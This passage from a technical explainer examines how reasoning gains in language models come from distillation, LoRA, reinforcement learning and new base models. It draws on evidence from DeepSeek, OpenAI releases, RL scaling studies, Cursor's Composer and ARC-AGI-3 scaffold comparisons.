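| GPT-4o | None | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Distillation | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Distillation | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
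| Qwen, 32 billion | RL without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest model beat GPT-4o on AIME, a mathematics competition, but was far behind it on science questions and programming, so its AIME score is a poor measure of its general ability. Comparing the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is more useful. The distilled version scored higher on every test, by 26 points on AIME.

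Distillation was probably also much cheaper than the RL run, which had to generate more than 5 million answers. The 800,000 distillation examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. DeepSeek had pretrained V3, which uses about as many parameters per token as the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, at about 5.6 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that speed, distilling into the 32-billion-parameter model would take 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours and cost $3,000 to $5,000. Fine-tuning on long answers is likely to be less efficient, but even several times that cost would be small.

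But this comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which had to exist before other models could be distilled from it. DeepSeek itself concludes that going beyond the current frontier may still need larger base models and more RL. Distillation mostly lets developers who are behind catch up faster. It can also help the leading developer, which can distill its latest model into cheaper ones within days.

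Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, reduced the amount of data much further. They selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, paired each with a written chain of reasoning from Google's Gemini, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Their software also controlled how long the model reasoned. When the model was about to stop early, the software appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the model ran too long, the software cut the reasoning off and made it answer.

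The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Appending "Wait" raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, but that is only two more problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence at best that appending "Wait" helps. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the same group later replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's in a follow-up called s1.1.

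If the 1,000 examples are about as long as DeepSeek's, each pass through them takes roughly one GPU-hour at the speed of V3's pretraining. A single training run should cost around $100 or less, even with several passes and much lower efficiency, although collecting the reasoning and testing different selections of examples cost more. A run this small can be finished in an afternoon, and AI agents have since begun to attempt such runs on their own.

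A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model much mathematics, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes the s1 experiments, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. The experiment supports this for the first large part of the gain. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, however, was trained on 800 times as many examples and scored at least 15 points higher on AIME. The two models had different teachers and starting checkpoints, so the extra data may not account for the whole difference, but fine-tuning could clearly add more than it did with the small dataset.

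### Training a small part of the weights

Full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model still needs a lot of memory, because the hardware has to hold the weights, a gradient for each weight and usually some running averages. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. As *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains, LoRA assumes that the change fine-tuning makes to such a matrix has a simple structure, so the product of two thin matrices can approximate it. If W is the original matrix with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

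W′ = W + (α/r) × A × B

A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant that scales the change. The rank r is much smaller than m or n. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, LoRA adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000, which is 128 times fewer.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects earlier comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the original LoRA experiments on GPT-3, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning with a rank of 8 or less and 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters. On more than 100 tasks with a much smaller model, LoRA scored about two points lower on average. The gap was wider for code and mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, LoRA at ranks of 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining and instruction tuning.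 A rank of 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

Differences in settings explain some of the disagreement over whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning. In one comparison, adapters on only two of the matrices in each attention layer did worse than full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. LoRA is also more sensitive to the learning rate, so a poorly chosen rate can make it look worse than it is. But some early reports of equal performance gave the best checkpoint's score on the same data used to select it, and few included tests of statistical significance. LoRA therefore seems a good default when the new material is limited, but a worse one when the model has to learn a large amount of code or mathematics.

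RL appears to fall in the first group. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA performs about as well as full training in RL, even at the lowest ranks, and gives an argument from information theory. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit. Apart from the format reward, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers therefore came with at most 5.3 million bits of feedback, less than a megabyte. A rank-1 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each, so about 41 such adapters could store all the feedback. Even fairly small models have hundreds of such matrices. The calculation is rough, since storing the rewards is not the same as learning from them, but it shows why RL may need only a small change to the weights.

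### Whether RL added the ability or elicited it

A small change that has a large effect might suggest that the ability was already there. DeepSeek's own descriptions offer support for both this view and the view that RL creates new abilities. *DeepSeek-R1* expresses the hope that unrestricted RL will produce novel reasoning capabilities, while Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained checkpoints have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock. V3-Base was also pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages in its data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is consistent with either view because it only measures single attempts.

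Researchers therefore compare pass@k for the base model and the RL-trained model over a range of k. They sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the average that DeepSeek reports. The final score is the mean over all problems in the test.

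Because scores are averaged over problems, a base model can overtake its RL-trained version as k, the number of attempts, grows. Imagine a base model that has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and an RL-trained version that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model leads by 60% to 5% on the first attempt, but after 18 attempts the base model has also solved about 60% of the problems, and its score keeps rising while the trained model's stays the same. In this example, RL would have made the model far more useful but also narrowed the set of problems it can solve.

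Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in real models. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up at large k and sometimes overtook them. The set of problems the models could solve often shrank as RL went on. Six popular RL algorithms gave similar results, and all fell well short of the base model's performance at large k. Distillation, by contrast, enabled models to solve problems they could not solve before.

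Pass@k has a weakness on tests like AIME, because wrong reasoning can end in the right number. A program that guessed a whole number from 0 to 999 at random would be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring the probability that the base model assigns to the RL-trained model's reasoning. They concluded that this reasoning already lies within the base model's range. Together, the two results are good evidence that the RL runs in the study mainly made existing solutions more frequent, but they don't establish a limit for RL in general.

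GRPO's formula suggests why this would happen. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong but follow the requested format, every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model therefore gets no signal from the problems just beyond its ability, from which it would learn the most. Meanwhile, training on the solvable problems makes the answers less varied, so some rare solutions disappear. The paper argues that the harder problems need outside structure, such as a curriculum, before rewards can help.

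DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But RL did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. Whether RL works seems to depend at least as much on what the base model has already learned as on its size.

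One reply to Yue and colleagues is that new abilities take longer to appear than most RL experiments last. R1-Zero gives this some support, since an experiment that stopped after 4,000 steps would have missed most of the increase in the model's use of the word "wait". However, a model can pick up a new writing habit without gaining a new ability, and only measuring pass@k at large k could distinguish the two.

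*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a stronger reply. It cites several studies in which pass@k rose substantially after RL, and argues that RL can combine smaller steps the model can already perform into new solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so even a thousand attempts would almost certainly fail. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance of solving the whole problem becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

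In this example, RL taught the model no new steps, but the model now solves problems that it could not solve in practice before. One could call this elicitation, because the model could already do each step, or a new ability, because in practice it could not combine them. The disagreement is partly about which term to use. The example also shows how both sets of experiments could be right. RL on problems that the base model sometimes solves would mostly raise pass@1, while RL on a good mix of short and long problems could also raise pass@k.

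Many of these experiments use Qwen models. Alibaba hasn't published their training data, which may include the benchmark problems. If a base model was trained on the answers, RL could raise its score just by making it reproduce them more reliably, and the base model's pass@k at large k would also be too high. Contamination would therefore make RL look both more effective and more like elicitation.

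DeepSeek removed from V3's pretraining data about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better check for contamination because it did not exist when the base model was trained. R1 scored 75% on it, against 79.8% on AIME 2024.

The same check can be made on one of the Qwen models. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so its training data could not have included the AIME 2025 problems or published reasoning from models like o1. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The advantage from RL is 14.4 points on the older test and 13.5 on the newer one, so memorized answers can explain very little of it. The gain is real, but because these scores are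 for single attempts, they don't show whether the base model already had the ability.

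## OpenAI from GPT-4o to GPT-6: how much came from new base models

DeepSeek's RL run shows how much a developer can improve one base model in eight days. OpenAI's releases span a longer period and are much less transparent. Between May 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, then the reasoning models o1 and o3, and then the GPT-5 series. It may have built all of them on a single base model.

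Epoch AI rates these models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no margin of error because they are fixed by definition.

| Model | Released | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
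| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 117.9 to 130.6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 129.7 to 139.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 131.4 to 139.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150.3 | 148.8 to 152.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |

OpenAI's score rose by 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and by almost 22 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The early scores are uncertain, but not enough to explain the difference.

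The gains also slowed within the sequence. They averaged about 2 points a month from GPT-4o to o1, 1 point a month from o1 to GPT-5, and half a point a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. That is roughly what we would expect if OpenAI was getting less and less out of the same base. The last figure is weak evidence, though, because GPT-5.2's true score could be from one point below GPT-5's to seven points above it.

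### Did one base model last 18 months?

Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and more RL compute alone produced 18 months of gains. They state this as fact without citing a source, and OpenAI has not named o3's base model.

Some other evidence fits the claim. Ho and Berg, who estimated how much reasoning training improves models, also thought o1 was probably built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the model codenamed Spud, later released as GPT-5.5, was "a new base" containing about two years of research. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, implies that none of the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had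 a base trained from scratch. But neither Brockman nor The Next Web identifies GPT-4o as the base of GPT-5.

"Post-training alone" is probably too strong a description. Kourabi and Patel themselves report that OpenAI feeds data from its programs back into midtraining (continued pretraining on selected data), and that this improves performance across the board. GPT-5 could therefore descend from the same pretraining run as GPT-4o and still have learned a lot from later text prediction.

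GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two days before o3, had no reasoning training, yet it scored 137.4 on the ECI, almost 8 points above the last version of GPT-4o. If it shares GPT-4o's base, then OpenAI had found a way to add those points without reasoning training. If it has a new base, then o3 and GPT-5 might have started from that one. Either way, it would be a mistake to credit RL with the whole rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

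### A better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI pretrained a larger base model during this period and released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored five points lower than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 by about 13 points, probably with less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times more compute than the one before. Epoch AI illustrates the change with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, so $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would match it, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited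 data and varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 actually cost closer to $500 million.

Why didn't OpenAI simply apply the new methods to GPT-4.5? Epoch AI thinks it ran out of time. RL at a new scale takes many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a larger model, which has to work through every practice task itself. The practice tasks also take time to build. Meanwhile Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for a model called GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. (That was the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores three points below GPT-4.5 on the ECI. The disappointment, if You is right, was about coding in particular.)

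GPT-5 was still expensive to develop, despite its smaller final run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the saving from the smaller run to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would match that budget in eight months, and further growth in RL would then substantially increase the total budget.

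### Whether AI progress sped up, and why

If reasoning training was as powerful as OpenAI's scores suggest, progress across the industry should have accelerated when developers adopted it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures. The first is the ECI. The second is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The study uses the logarithm of this length, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The third combines individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no external tools.

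Any sufficiently flexible curve will bend to fit past data, so the study judged its candidates by their predictions. There were eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. The procedure was to:

1. fit each curve to the early data only;
2. measure how far its predictions for the following six months were from what actually happened;
3. add one more observation and repeat.

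The study ran this on four versions of each dataset, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also checked whether leaving out single observations changed which curve ranked first.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line was the best predictor.

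The case that reasoning models caused the acceleration rests on that pair of lines and on timing. This is decent evidence, but within the same few months developers used more RL, models wrote out their reasoning, and users paid for much more computing per answer. Epoch AI does not separate the effects of these changes. Other accelerating curves that don't distinguish between kinds of model also predicted individual measures well. The timing also matches only loosely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 for the ECI, five months before o1-preview, and to October 2024 for METR's time horizon.

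The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming, the fields that suit RL best. WeirdML V2 also involves programming, but developers have not trained much for its restrictive conditions, which could explain why it did not accelerate. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

A more basic problem is that the study compares models with and without reasoning training, regardless of which base models they were built on. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from more pretraining over the same period. If they are right, some of the steeper slope must come from better base models. OpenAI's sequence of models would be a cleaner experiment if the company confirmed which base models it used.

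### How gains grow with RL compute

How long can a developer continue on one base? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, about four times as many as R1-Zero's training run and on newer chips. They trained models on mathematics problems and, every 100 steps, measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. For a fixed base model and dataset, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

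R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1 reaches 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours. Doubling that to 4,000 adds 6.7 percentage points, and the next three doublings add 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1. By 32,000 GPU-hours the model is at almost 58%, and further RL can add at most about two and a half points.

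To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters and predicted the next 50,000. The run followed the prediction closely. So did a run on a much larger Llama 4 model, for which they fitted the formula to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the prediction to 45,000.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe, including its numerical precision. RL software usually has one program that writes answers and another that updates the weights, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors significantly harm training. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs mostly removed the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, changed how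 fast the model approached the ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling itself. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs can pick the wrong one.

The base model matters even more than the recipe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the larger model in the study by Khatri and colleagues matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. It calls model scale the most effective of the ways they tried to extend RL. A developer whose gains from RL are flattening out therefore has a good reason to train a new base model.

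It is much harder to tell how close a given developer is to its ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Before that, a logarithmic law, in which every doubling of compute improves performance by the same amount, fits just as well as a curve with a ceiling. Predictions from either law were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also extended their curve by factors of only 2 and 2.8 when they tested it. OpenAI used roughly ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, which is well outside the range in which anyone has publicly checked these curves.

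### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord uses OpenAI's charts to estimate that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing of the marks shows that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

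The slope for RL is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase (100 × 100). A chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar result, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining, using two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more training compute, which was the usual increase from one GPT generation to the next. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, matching that improvement would take a million times more RL compute.

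Yet in 2024 and 2025 RL seemed to bring large gains for little extra compute, because it started from almost no compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, or 5.5 times. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that October that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, but that RL could then no longer be scaled up with little extra compute.

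The arithmetic about costs is hard to dispute, but the exchange rates are less certain. They come mostly from one company's results on one competition, and they rely on test percentages, where a rise from 20% to 50% may be much easier than one from 50% to 80%. The figure of a million also multiplies several rough estimates. By Ord's rates, tripling RL compute is as useful as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of about 1.4. But Epoch AI wrote a month earlier that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Both could be right if they describe different stages of RL scaling, because the first RL on a new base model gains far more than later doublings of RL compute.

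Epoch AI points out that any given capability quickly becomes cheaper to reach. This does not change the slopes, and mainly weakens the conclusion that users will keep paying for the gains. The results of Khatri and colleagues support both sides, because a better recipe can raise the ceiling by nine points without extra compute, but every recipe they tested has a ceiling.

### Composer: most of the compute after someone else's pretraining

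Cursor's further training now takes far more than a negligible amount of compute. For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled up RL alone, but for Composer 2 it added a phase before RL. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor took Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it on a code-heavy mix of data, and then applied RL. Cursor found that the better the model became at predicting text in the first phase, the better it did after RL. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the first phase aims to improve the model's knowledge and "latent coding ability", which RL then turns into working code.

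Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi, and that the public learned about the base by accident when a developer noticed the name in an internal identifier. A Cursor co-founder then acknowledged the omission, and Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Without that discovery, outsiders might still credit Cursor with the whole model.

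Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base, which would mean that Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot. Cursor's 85% share for Composer 2.5 would be 5.7 times Moonshot's compute, so Cursor seems to have almost doubled its additional training between the two releases. These shares include continued pretraining, and Cursor has not said how much of the compute went to RL.

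Outside testing gives some support for the quality of the result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding-agent index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and second on both time and cost per task. A company can therefore get close to the frontier in one field without pretraining its own base model. But Cursor needed a strong, recent base from someone else, and it trained the model inside a copy of its own scaffold, so the result may not carry over to other products or to work other than coding.

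### New base models in 2026

OpenAI returned to new base models with GPT-5.5, which it released on 23 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that Brockman described it at the launch as a sharper thinker than GPT-5.4 that uses fewer tokens. If the company's description of its own product is accurate, this reverses the pattern that worries Ord, in which RL made models better partly by making their answers longer. A better base model may need less written reasoning to reach the same answer.

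The evidence for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, is less direct. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals when asked whether it was a new pretrain. He did say that it was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. This doesn't establish whether the base model was new, because he gave neither the length of the run nor the split between pretraining and RL. The GPU count is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but doesn't confirm it.

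OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Astra's system card, which describes its safety testing, lists changes to the mix of pretraining data among the improvements in alignment. Such changes can only affect a model through new or continued pretraining, so Astra very likely had one or the other.

Astra's scores don't show what caused its improvement. It scored 64.6% on a test of scientific work at the command line, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems, up from 83.0%. It gained only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 on Artificial Analysis's broad index. These uneven gains could come from targeted RL, and OpenAI mentions targeted training for professional work. A better base model could also produce this pattern, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, which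 left little room for improvement.

### Why the credit can't be divided exactly

Even complete records of training compute would not show how much of OpenAI's progress came from new base models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. An experiment on a small model may improve pretraining, RL or both, and the final run's compute total doesn't show which. A larger model can also write training data for a smaller one. Some of the smaller model's ability then comes from the larger model's pretraining, which the smaller model's compute figures leave out.

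Better base models also make RL more effective, as Cursor found, so the separate gains from a new base and new post-training don't add up to the combined gain. Suppose an old base with old post-training scores 40. A new base alone raises the score to 48, new post-training alone raises it to 52, and both together raise it to 70. The new base then accounts for 8 of the 30 points if it is added before the new post-training, and 18 if it is added after. Both answers are correct, and averaging them would only be a convention.

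A developer could at least run its old post-training on the new base model and its new post-training on the old one, then publish all four scores. OpenAI publishes scores for finished models, which correspond to the 40 and the 70.

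## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scaffolds, different scores

A scaffold's effect is easier to isolate than a base model's, because outsiders can run the same finished model in two scaffolds and compare the scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that develops tests of general intelligence, did this with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other, and the higher score cost less to produce.

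### A test that depends on memory

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 simple video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no instructions about the rules or the goal. Later levels combine rules the player had to discover in earlier ones. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it on their first attempt.

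Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and another 55 for a competition.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needed:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number that a fairly efficient first-time human player needed. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the last level is worth 6/21, or 29%, of the score. A model that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or 14%.

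Most of the score therefore comes from late levels, where the model needs rules it worked out many moves earlier. Keeping the whole game in context is difficult. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold keeps 175,000 characters of history, which can hold at most 42 frames because each frame has 4,096 cells. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) counted the model's actions in 16 runs on four games and found between 92 and 365 per run.

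Dropping old turns does little harm if the model can look up what it lost. Lencevicius tested this on GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, in a simpler artificial task. The model saw a fact, worked through some routine steps, and then needed the fact to choose among ten options. It was right in all 200 episodes with the full history, and also when the scaffold dropped the oldest turns but let it look the fact up again. When it could not look the fact up, it was right in 15 episodes (7.5%), about what guessing would give. Inviting the model to keep notes raised its success rate only to 28.5%, because its notes still held the fact in 21.5% of episodes.

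### How the two scaffolds work

The Standard scaffold repeats four steps:

1. It sends the model its instructions, the history so far and the current frame. The instructions invite the model to include in its reply anything it wants to carry forward.
2. The model reasons in private, then writes a reply with its next action and any notes.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the reply and the new frame to the history. It discards the private reasoning.
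4. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the scaffold drops the oldest turns.

A fact from early in the game survives only if the model writes it down and keeps repeating it.

The Provider Adapter uses the memory features of the company that makes the model:

1. It sends the current frame together with the earlier conversation, including the model's private reasoning from previous turns. ARC Prize can pass this reasoning back without being able to read it.
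2. The model reasons further and chooses an action. It gets no invitation to keep notes.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and keeps both the reply and the reasoning.
4. When the conversation becomes too long, the model writes a summary that replaces the old turns. This is called compaction.

ARC Prize does not normally let models run code or use other tools in its tests, so the main difference between the two scaffolds is what the model can remember.

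### OpenAI turns on two settings

A dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, led to the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record score of 30.16% for Anthropic's model on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's researchers had noticed that Sol spent a long time on every move. Without its earlier reasoning, it had to work out the game again each time. They built their own version of the scaffold, which kept the reasoning and used compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

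The gain is therefore 2.9-fold. The official 7.8% comes from different games than the 38.3%, so comparing the two would make the gain look almost fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's official 30.2%.

### Astra in both scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both scaffolds on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

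| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands, Standard | Cost in thousands, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26.1 | $17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37.3 | $18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40.7 | $18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48.1 | $19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38.2 | $21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49.8 | $23.5 |

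Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores may be noise, but the gap between the scaffolds is far too large and consistent to be noise.

The Provider Adapter was also more efficient. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster. That is unusual, since the agents in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey needed much more inference to achieve their gains. Astra's best run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

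Oddly, Astra's Standard score was higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard scaffold keeps. The difference could also be chance, since each setting was run only once.

### Which setting makes the difference?

OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two settings, but the bottom row of Astra's results gives some evidence about each one. If Astra really did no private reasoning in those runs, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, so the 61-point gap must come from compaction or from smaller differences, such as the message format.

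Lencevicius tried to separate the settings directly by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changing one feature at a time.

| Old turns | Invitation to keep notes | Earlier reasoning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | Discarded | 9.2 |
| Summarized | Yes | Discarded | 63.1 |
| Summarized | No | Discarded | 36.3 |
| Summarized | No | Preserved | 71.8 |

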